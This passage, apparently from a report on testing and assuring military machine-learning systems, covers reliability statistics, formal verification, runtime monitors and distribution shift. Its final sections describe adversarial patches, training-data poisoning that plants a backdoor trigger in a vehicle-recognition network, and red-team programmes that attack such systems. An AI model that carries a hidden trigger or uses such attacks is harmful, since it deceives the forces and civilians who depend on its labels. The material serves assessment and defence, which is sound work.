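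Testing can still support moderate reliability claims. Ashmore (2014), of Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in every case. Testers could check the drone aid's limits of 10 per cent misses and 4 per cent false labels with a few hundred vehicles. But showing that a weapon attacks civilians in fewer than one engagement in a million would take about 3 million realistic, independent engagements without such an attack.

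### Adding evidence from before the test

The figure of 275 million miles leaves out what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayes' theorem to include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. A test with no failures shifts probability towards low failure rates, because that result is more likely when the failure rate is low.

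Few assessors could defend a complete prior. The method that Zhao and colleagues use, conservative Bayesian inference, therefore asks for a more limited statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target e. It then finds the prior that fits this statement but gives the least favourable answer. If θ is the assessor's confidence before the test, then after n trials without a failure the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p (where p is above e) is at least

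θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the driving example, e is a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. One who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million, more than the original 275 million. For the one-in-1,000 claim, with a target of one in 100,000, the same formula gives 755 trials for the confident assessor and about 5,190 for the doubtful one.

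The saving depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90 per cent prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by established methods. An aid made of one large network has no such part to support the figure. The method can also require more testing than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths and a stricter limit, the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needed 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in the classical calculation.

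Commanders may care less about a system's failure rate than about whether it will complete its next missions without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of such failure-free operation. Their results also depend on what the assessor can justify believing before the test.

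### Why frames are not independent trials

Frames from the same flight share the same light, weather and terrain, and often the same vehicles, so each further frame adds little evidence. Recording 3,000 frames on one flight therefore does not provide the 2,995 independent trials needed for a one-in-1,000 claim.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs can drift into a range that the software handles badly and stay there. A first error can corrupt the program's internal state and make further errors more likely. The environment can also become more demanding, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather.

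A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose testers record m frames on each flight, and r is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same flight, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for frames that always succeed or fail together. N frames are then worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent trials. With 30 flights, 100 frames per flight and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth 3,000/50.5, or about 59. If the aid makes no errors, the result supports only a failure rate below about 5 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

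| Flights | Frames per flight | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate supported by a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 100 | 119 | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 100 | 2,970 | 0.1% |

Recording ten times as many frames on the same 30 flights adds almost no evidence of reliability, while doubling the number of flights halves the failure rate testers can claim. A test report should therefore state how many flights, places and days the data came from, as well as the number of frames.

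The correction is approximate because statisticians designed it for averages, not for tests without failures. The correlation r is also hard to know, because a test in which every frame succeeds contains no information about how failures cluster. Testers have to estimate r from earlier trials or assume a high value. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a test without failures should give an assessor less confidence than a test with some. A long run of successes may mean that the system is reliable or that the trials were nearly copies of one another.

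### When military vehicles are rare

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common military vehicles are, and it can be very small even when the error rates are low. Suppose tests have shown that the drone aid detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of civilian ones. It is then used in a region where one vehicle in 1,000 is military. Among 100,000 vehicles, 100 are military, and the aid flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 civilian vehicles. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged vehicles, about 9 per cent, are military.

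A test set with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles would hide this problem. The aid would flag 95 of every 100 military vehicles and one of every 100 civilian ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Developers have good reason to use such sets, since they would otherwise have to collect 1,000 pictures to obtain one military vehicle. But they must then recalculate the share of correct alarms using the proportion of military vehicles expected in operation.

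For half of the aid's alarms to be correct in that region, its false-alarm rate must fall from 1 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent. To support that rate, the aid would have to be tested on about 3,150 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Tests on military vehicles don't count towards this total because they can reveal only misses.

Testers therefore need separate counts of misses and false alarms. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records showing when a classifier failed, but not which of the two errors it made, can lead even cautious assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also warn that a popular summary score, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold, can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other,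 as military vehicles are here. Plots of precision against recall show the problem more clearly.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

The 5 per cent risk of a lucky pass applies to a single test fully planned in advance. Suppose a developer calculates 20 measures of an inadequate aid, each with a 5 per cent chance of reaching its target by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one reaches its target is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a developer who reports only the best one still claims more confidence than the test supports. Trying many versions of a network on the same test pictures and reporting only the best result has a similar effect.

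Extending a test after a failure can also raise the chance that an unreliable system passes. Testers might plan 2,995 trials for the one-in-1,000 claim, with no failures allowed, and see one failure. If they then extend the test to 4,742 trials, the length that would have allowed one failure had they chosen it from the start, an aid with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent, and another extension after a second failure would raise it again.

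*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes two hypothetical cases, one of which concerns an armed force buying counter-drone radar. The buyer requires at least 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer trains its network only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee adjusts the data until the measured accuracy meets the requirement. After the purchase, the buyer asks to see the research design, but the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrets. During an attack in a hailstorm, the radar triggers too early and the base is destroyed.

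In the other case, a start-up trains and validates its network only on fixed-wing drones and doesn't tell the buyer. The system then misses a drone with rotors. Both cases are invented, so they illustrate how a figure can mislead but are not evidence of how often this happens with suppliers.

Janssens and Middeldorp recommend preregistration, in which the developer records the research design and any later updates so that a buyer can compare the plan with the reported result. This would expose a change of measure or a discarded set of flights. It would help less in the fixed-wing case if nobody reading the plan thought to ask about rotors. The American operational test manual requires independent test pictures, which are more likely to reveal that gap. Testers would still have to decide on the measures, exclusions and number of trials before opening the test set, and replace the pictures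 once developers have tuned a network to the results.

### New versions and new conditions

A retrained network is in effect a new system, so any claim about its reliability must be reassessed. Retraining the drone aid to correct one miss, for example, may introduce an error elsewhere. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, and concludes that each version of a self-driving car needs some road testing. A team that retrained every month and wanted to support the one-in-1,000 claim afresh each time would need about 100 independent trials a day.

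Earlier results can still provide some evidence if engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had completed the 69 million miles in the example above. If the assessor was certain that a new version was at least as safe, the new version needed no further miles. With 99 per cent confidence, it needed about 19 million more, and with 80 per cent confidence, about 170 million more. A modest doubt about the change can therefore require more testing than the original claim did. Repeating the tests on the old pictures helps to detect new errors, but engineers may have tuned the new network to those pictures.

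The same figures apply when the unchanged car moves to another city. If the drone aid moves to a place where only the share of vehicles that are military differs, testers can use its existing error rates to recalculate the proportion of its alarms that are correct. If the images also differ, as they would after a move from farmland to a snow-covered town, testers need to run new trials there.

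## Mathematical proof and runtime monitors

Tests only sample a system's behaviour. Formal verification uses a program to analyse the network's weights and try to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range.

### How a program verifies a network

Engineers first write the property as a formula. Consider a tiny network that helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its input x is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. Its output y is the size of the steering correction in degrees. Two hidden neurons feed one output neuron:

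h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks use it. Suppose the engineers want to show that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees within a metre of the centreline:

for every x with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1.5

The program next calculates bounds for each layer from the bounds on the layer before. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to settle the question because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at the same time, which no value of x can cause.

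The program therefore splits the range at 0, where the neurons switch on and off. If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1. If x is 0 or less, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1. In both cases y is at most 1, and together they cover the whole range, which completes the proof. If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.8 instead, the program would have returned a counterexample, such as x = 1, where y = 1.

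Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. The program can bound each neuron's value with straight lines instead of a highest and lowest value. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel.

The program may also return no answer. Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Programs can usually rule out most cases without examining them, but they sometimes run out of time before establishing whether the property is true.

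### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, became the standard example for this research. It gives an aircraft one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. Its developers first stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. As an alternative, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A network scores the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

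Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that these simulations cannot rule out faulty advice in situations between the ones tested. Their method extends simplex, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU equations, then fixes the broken equations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that neuron's equation. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

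The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. Of 171 checks, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. For example, it proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. Checking the slowest property took about 110 hours for 41 networks and gave no answer for four others.

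All but one of the counterexamples concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the formula was stricter than it needed to be. When a program finds a mismatch between a network and a formula, people have to decide which is wrong.

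### What current tools can handle

Verification has become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, including those below.

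| Networks | Parameters (weights and similar coefficients) | Cases settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a case is to settle. Some of the VGG16 cases were easier because they allowed only one pixel to change. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, contain more complicated functions, and the tool settled fewer of their cases even though the benchmark used unusually small networks. The transformer and 100-class benchmarks also excluded pictures that simple methods could settle, so the two lower scores understate the tool's performance on ordinary pictures.

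Most proofs about image classifiers concern robustness, meaning that a picture keeps its correct label when no pixel's brightness changes by more than a small, fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to make such proofs easier and tested on small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 85 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 60 per cent of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, which is less than 1 per cent. It ran out of time on another 14 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled only 58 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35 per cent.

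Snow on a truck changes many pixels by far more than 3 per cent, so these proofs would not cover it. Each proof also applies only to pictures very close to one test picture. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a result for the test pictures, and it may be lower for pictures taken in another place or season.

The verification programs can contain faults. Eight of the 13 tools produced at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though a bug in one tool accounted for most of these results. The winner had one such result. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which the organisers can check by running them through the network. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark's proposers had excluded most pictures with known counterexamples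 and warn that it may not reveal false proofs. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's own rounding prevents a full guarantee. If the drone's processor stores weights less precisely than the computer used for the proof, engineers need to verify the version on the drone or show that the property holds with enough margin to allow for the difference.

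### Properties that nobody can write down

Formal verification is limited mainly by the need to state the property exactly. Engineers can do this for one of the ACAS Xu properties, which is that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. For every distance, direction, heading and pair of speeds within stated ranges, the score for "strong right" must be the lowest of the five. "Never turn towards the intruder" takes the same form, because it also concerns a few numbers with a physical meaning.

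The drone aid's input is the brightness of perhaps a million pixels. To prove that it recognises civilian trucks, engineers would need a formula over those pixel values that is true of every picture of a civilian truck and false of every other picture. With such a formula, they would not need the network. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, lists the lack of formal specifications among the reasons perception networks are hard to analyse, along with their size and their sensitivity to small changes in the environment. Engineers can prove properties of the rules in a neurosymbolic system, but only in terms of the symbols that the perception network supplies.

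Researchers can partly avoid the problem by generating the pictures from a few numbers. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, a network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four more numbers to vary the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools check that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases. A proof covers every picture the first network can draw within the stated range, but a real camera may record scenes that this network never draws.

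Another approach is to verify the rest of the system while assuming that perception is accurate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from a picture of the taxiway. The analysis uses a simplified model of the aircraft's motion to identify the conditions these estimates must meet for the aircraft to remain safe. This avoids the need to define a taxiway in pixels, but a monitor must check during operation that the assumption holds.

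### How a runtime monitor works

When engineers cannot verify the learned component, they usually add a runtime monitor, which hands control to a simpler backup when it detects danger. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) says a monitor can check the network's inputs, internal activity and outputs, as well as the state of the whole vehicle. The vehicle's state is often the easiest of these to turn into a rule. For example, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets a limit of 2 metres either side of the centreline for a taxiing drone.

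The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches the limit, because braking takes time. Let c be the measured distance from the centreline, e the largest likely error in that measurement and φ the angle at which the aircraft is heading away from the line. At speed v and with braking b, the aircraft needs v²/2b metres to stop. The monitor should order a halt when

c + (v²/2b) sin φ + e ≥ 2

Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 metres a second, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and is heading 2 degrees off course. It needs 20 metres to stop and drifts 0.7 metres sideways while stopping. If the measurement error is 0.5 metres, the monitor must order a halt when the aircraft is 0.8 metres from the centreline. At half the speed, the monitor can wait until the aircraft is 1.33 metres away. If the error is 1.5 metres, it must halt the faster aircraft even on the centreline. A simple monitor with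 poor measurements can therefore be safe but make the aircraft useless.

### The Assured Autonomy taxiing demonstration

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded work on this design in its Assured Autonomy programme. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, one team came from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. It studied a system for taxiing aircraft in which a neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images and a controller uses that estimate to steer.

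Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to taxi aircraft. In a flight simulator, an automatic search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The researchers used such failures to diagnose and retrain the network. Unlike verification, this kind of search cannot show that no failures remain.

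The Collins team deliberately caused failures. It trained one network only on morning pictures and ran it at 16:00, first without monitors and then with them. It trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both monitored cases.

Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without the network, one using satellite navigation, one conventional image processing and one motion sensors. The system used satellite navigation by default and switched to another source if the signal failed or became less accurate. A separate monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, which helped the system resume after a temporary intervention. Another component commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The team generated this component, and the one that chose between monitors, from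 formal specifications with proofs of correctness. Such proofs are feasible because both components use only a few well-defined quantities.

Cofer does not report how many runs the team made or how often the monitors intervened. The demonstration shows that the design can contain the effects of a fault that engineers planted, but it provides no basis for estimating a failure rate.

### Whether a monitor makes the system reliable

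A monitor can reduce the evidence needed about the network. Suppose the network would take the aircraft off the runway once in 100 runs, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent this once in 1,000 such cases. The aircraft then leaves the runway once in 100,000 runs. By the rule of 3/p, testing that rate directly would require about 300,000 runs without an accident. Testing the monitor alone would require about 3,000 cases in which the network strays, and engineers can produce these deliberately, as the Collins team did.

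This saving depends on the planted faults resembling real ones. The monitor must also work in the conditions that cause the network to fail. Low sun could mislead both the network and a monitor that uses the same camera, which is a good reason to use other sensors as well. If an opponent jams satellite navigation, the system must rely on its less accurate monitors or stop more often.

Frequent interventions can make a mission fail even if they prevent accidents. Suppose a surveillance drone's monitor makes a decision every second and sends the drone home at any alarm. If one decision in 10,000 is a false alarm and errors are independent, the drone has a 30 per cent chance of turning back needlessly during a one-hour flight. With one false alarm in 1,000, the chance is 97 per cent. In practice, false alarms will cluster, so fewer flights may end early. A test report should still give the rate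 of needless interventions as well as the rate of accidents. The taxiing system's option to slow down was meant to reduce unnecessary stops, since a slower aircraft can safely wait longer for a better estimate.

Engineers can also train the switch by trial and error. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) reports that a learned switch consistently performed better than one designed by hand. But a learned switch needs assurance of its own, which removes much of the advantage of a simple monitor.

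The backup is also more complicated in flight, because the aircraft cannot simply stop. The Collins design for the programme's next problem, collision avoidance, included a conventional avoidance function as the backup. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They often can for position, speed and altitude.

Runtime monitors probably can't catch a wrong target label. A monitor would have to recognise ambulances to detect that the drone aid had mistaken one for a military truck, so it would need the same evidence of reliability as the aid. A second neural network used as the monitor might make the same mistakes. Simple monitors can still limit the consequences, for example by preventing a weapon from attacking outside a set area or after a set time, but they cannot identify who is in a vehicle inside that area.

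The closest thing to a backup is to withhold the label and ask the operator to decide, which can work for surveillance. For a weapon, holding fire protects civilians but may expose troops to the attack it was meant to stop, so neither firing nor holding fire is always safe. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images will also miss some errors. For example, an ambulance with mud over its red cross may look so much like the military trucks in the training data that the network labels it "military" with a high score.

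## Laboratory tests under changed conditions and deliberate attack

Proofs and simple monitors give little help with vehicle recognition, so engineers have to count the errors a recogniser makes when they introduce snow, a new sensor or camouflage.

### Changing one factor at a time

In a controlled stress test, engineers keep the network's weights and threshold fixed, change one factor and measure how far performance falls. For the drone aid, they could photograph the same 200 military vehicles from the same altitude at the same hour, first uncovered and then under nets. If recall falls from 90 to 54 per cent, the nets account for the loss, and the relative drop is

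(90 − 54) / 90 = 40 per cent

If the crew had photographed the vehicles under nets at dusk, nobody could tell how much of the drop in performance was due to the nets and how much to the poor light.

Collecting new pictures is expensive, so many researchers alter existing ones by computer. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes a common set of 15 alterations, including fog, frost, blur and sensor noise. Each altered picture has an otherwise identical original, which makes the comparison fair, but computer-made fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect a network's performance.

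### Radar recognition in new scenes and at new angles

Synthetic aperture radar uses echoes collected by a moving aircraft to make detailed images of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. Since the 1990s, researchers have mostly tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, an American set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 per cent of the test images. However, the standard test differs very little from the training conditions. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains that networks learn from images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees.

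*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project of China's National University of Defense Technology, introduced a harder set of radar images with 40 civilian vehicle types, five scenes and four angles. Methods that had done well on older data performed poorly when the angle or scene changed. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used this set and the older MSTAR set to test how much of a high score comes from the vehicle itself. On MSTAR, a network given only the ground around a blanked-out vehicle still identified the vehicle type correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

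The next experiment used the Chinese images, with networks trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the blanked-out square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

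The background helped the network in familiar scenes but misled it in new ones, where hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The last row is a control, which shows that the vehicle's position in the image revealed little. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8 per cent on whole images in new scenes.

The fall from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent may overstate the effect of scenery. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so near-copies of the training images may have raised the familiar-scene score. The work is also a preprint by one author, mostly on one type of network. But hiding the background helped in all three new scenes, and near-copies cannot explain that.

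Viewing angle affected accuracy almost as much. Shaya gave every network the same number of training images and varied only the angles they came from. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy.

Real reference collections often lack some vehicles at some angles. To imitate this, Shaya trained the network on 30 vehicle types at the test angle but withheld images of another ten at that angle. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the ten fell to 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when the network had seen no vehicle at that angle. The network misidentified 90 per cent of the images of these ten as one of the other 30 types. It recognised those 30 fairly well, so a user might reasonably have trusted it at that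 angle.

### Cameras in smoke, dust and darkness

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three networks that find people in drone pictures for search and rescue. They simulated nine changes in conditions at three strengths each, and chose each network's threshold once, on clear pictures, as a team in the field would have to. On one of their two sets of pictures, the networks lost at most 11 per cent of their recall in simulated rain. In the deepest simulated dusk, with about a twentieth of the original light, none of the networks found anyone in either set.

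In a further test on 300 real night pictures, the system found two of the 759 people shown. Extra training on milder simulated darkness restored some recall in the simulated dusk but did not help on the real night pictures. Engineers who had checked the extra training only in simulation would have thought it partly successful.

The results also show that it is hard to predict a network's performance in one condition from its performance in another. At their strongest, simulated smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the pictures by almost the same amount, yet one network's recall was 39 per cent in smoke and 6 per cent in dust. The paper is a preprint by two authors at a high school, so other teams should repeat the work, which the published code makes easy.

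An average score can hide how much a detector's performance varies with the type of change. *REOBench* (2025) applied 12 changes to overhead pictures and scored detectors out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. One model, SatMAE, fell from 62.3 on clear pictures to an average of 56.8 on changed ones. It scored 60.9 when the picture shifted sideways and 51.6 when its scale changed. A drone that often changes altitude would encounter scale changes more often than the average reflects.

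### Whether the scores give a warning

A network that performs badly in snow would be less dangerous if its confidence scores fell along with its accuracy. Scores are calibrated when they match the share of labels that are correct. Suppose the drone aid gives 100 labels a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.7. If 90 of the first group and 70 of the second are correct, the scores are calibrated. If only 65 and 50 are correct after snowfall, the scores are too high by 25 and 20 points, an average calibration error of 22.5 points. An operator who accepts every label scored 0.9 would then be wrong 35 times in 100 instead of 10.

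A recognition aid can be well calibrated but poor at recognition. If 5 per cent of the vehicles on a road are military, an aid that gives every vehicle a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling military vehicles from civilian ones.

Calibration can also fail when the pictures look the same but the proportion of military vehicles changes. If engineers calibrate the aid on a test set that is half military, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. In a region where one vehicle in 1,000 is military, the odds become 9 × 1/999, and the same score means a probability of about 0.9 per cent. Engineers can correct the scores for a known change in that proportion, but this correction does not work for changes in the pictures themselves, such as those caused by snow.

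A detector that flags unfamiliar pictures, like the one in the Collins taxiing system, is useful here only if it flags the pictures the aid mislabels. Suppose the aid mislabels 300 of 1,000 pictures in a new region, and the detector sends 500 pictures to an operator, including 200 of the mislabelled ones. The aid still mislabels 100 of the remaining 500, so its error rate has fallen only from 30 to 20 per cent, and the operator must examine half the pictures.

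Both safeguards tend to weaken under distribution shift, because engineers set them using pictures they already have. The experiments above give only indirect evidence of how much. Shaya describes the mistakes about missing vehicles as confident, but counted labels without reporting confidence scores, and the network could not answer "unknown". Calibration would have helped little with the night pictures, because the networks mostly produced no detection for an operator to doubt. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that a frame in which the network has missed everyone looks the same as an empty one.

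Some changes in conditions are easier to detect without a neural network. A radar operator knows the viewing angle, so Shaya suggests passing an image to an analyst whenever the reference collection has no image of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle. This rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to check, though Shaya did not test it. It would not detect a new kind of camouflage, because no instrument on the aircraft records that.

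### Inputs designed to deceive

Deliberate attacks differ from changed conditions such as snow because an opponent can look for the network's weaknesses. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often almost imperceptibly, to make a network err. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a picture, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches for a change to the picture that increases the loss. Formal verification can rule out errors caused by very small changes to a particular picture, but an opponent can make larger changes.

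Digital attacks alter an image after the camera has recorded it, so an opponent in war would first need access to the data link or the computer. Physical attacks alter the scene, for instance with a printed patch on a vehicle. They need no such access, but the patch must keep working as distance, light and viewing angle change. DARPA (2019) describes an example in which changes to a stop sign led a network to read it as a 45 mph limit, while a person would still have seen a stop sign. Success on digital images alone is weak evidence that a painted or printed version of the attack would deceive a moving drone.

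Testers can also misjudge a defence by scoring it on how often it spots a patch, as some researchers do. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found this measure unsuitable for comparing defences and used object-detection performance and the attack's success rate instead. A defence might find and blank out every patch, yet leave too little of a truck visible for the network to recognise it. The paper also tests defences against attackers who adapt to them.

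DARPA created its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against broad classes of attack. DARPA's *GARD* describes existing defences as effective only against particular attacks, while attacks were becoming stronger and needed less knowledge of the target. The programme produced a platform for repeatable tests, a software toolbox and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA passed GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and cites budget papers describing existing defences as brittle. DARPA's public summary gives no figure for how much protection GARD's own defences add. A programme office can use the tools to measure a weakness, but their availability does not show that the weakness has been removed.

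### Tampering with training data

An opponent may also attack the network before it enters service through data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data so that the network learns something its developers did not intend. One form creates a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. A poisoned drone aid might recognise trucks normally but label any truck with a certain roof marking as civilian. If none of 3,000 test pictures contains the marking, the aid could pass every test and still fail whenever the marking appears.

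Poisoning is a supply-chain risk because training pictures, labels and partly trained models often come from outside suppliers. *AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns attacks on leading AI companies, divides a typical attack into two phases. Attackers first get into the developer's systems, through the network, stolen passwords or an insider, and then interfere with the model's development. Conventional security teams know how to test the first phase but usually lack expertise in the second.

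An attacker does not always need to break into a computer system to poison training data. Bastian (2025) lists manipulating the environment as another way in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a DARPA briefing for bidders. If an armed force retrains its drone aid on footage from the front, some of that footage may show scenes that its opponent can arrange.

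Jordan and Sparrow warn that a model's dependence on its training data makes the effects of corrupted data hard to trace. Developers can record where each picture came from, limit who may change the labels and have different people hold the test pictures. These precautions make tampering harder but cannot show that a finished network has no trigger.

### What an enemy would need to know

An attack's success rate in the laboratory is a poor estimate of how often it would work in battle, because laboratory conditions favour the attacker. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy may not have the model's weights, know its threshold or be able to choose the drone's approach. Other sensors may also reveal a vehicle that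 has deceived the camera.

DARPA's SABER programme aims to measure that difference. Its red team, a group that plays the enemy, will attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone, using physical objects, electronic warfare, cyber access and adversarial inputs. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will work with four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, and will also test poisoned data pipelines. Comparing results across these levels would show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

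SABER's main score needs careful reading. For the ground vehicle, let P be its average speed under attack divided by its speed without attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. The red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

R is 2.14 when the weights are equal, P = 0.4 and T = C = 0.5. If the team prepares the same attack faster, so that T falls to 0.2, R rises by 27 per cent. This exceeds the programme's 20 per cent target, although the vehicle is no slower than before. R measures the red team's progress, so a commander would need to see P separately.

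DARPA appears to have published no results from these exercises by early November 2026. The programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication, so the lack of published results is little indication of what the team found. Bastian stated in 2025 that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's public page, describes the security risks of these systems in operation as largely unknown, which is not evidence that the risks are small.

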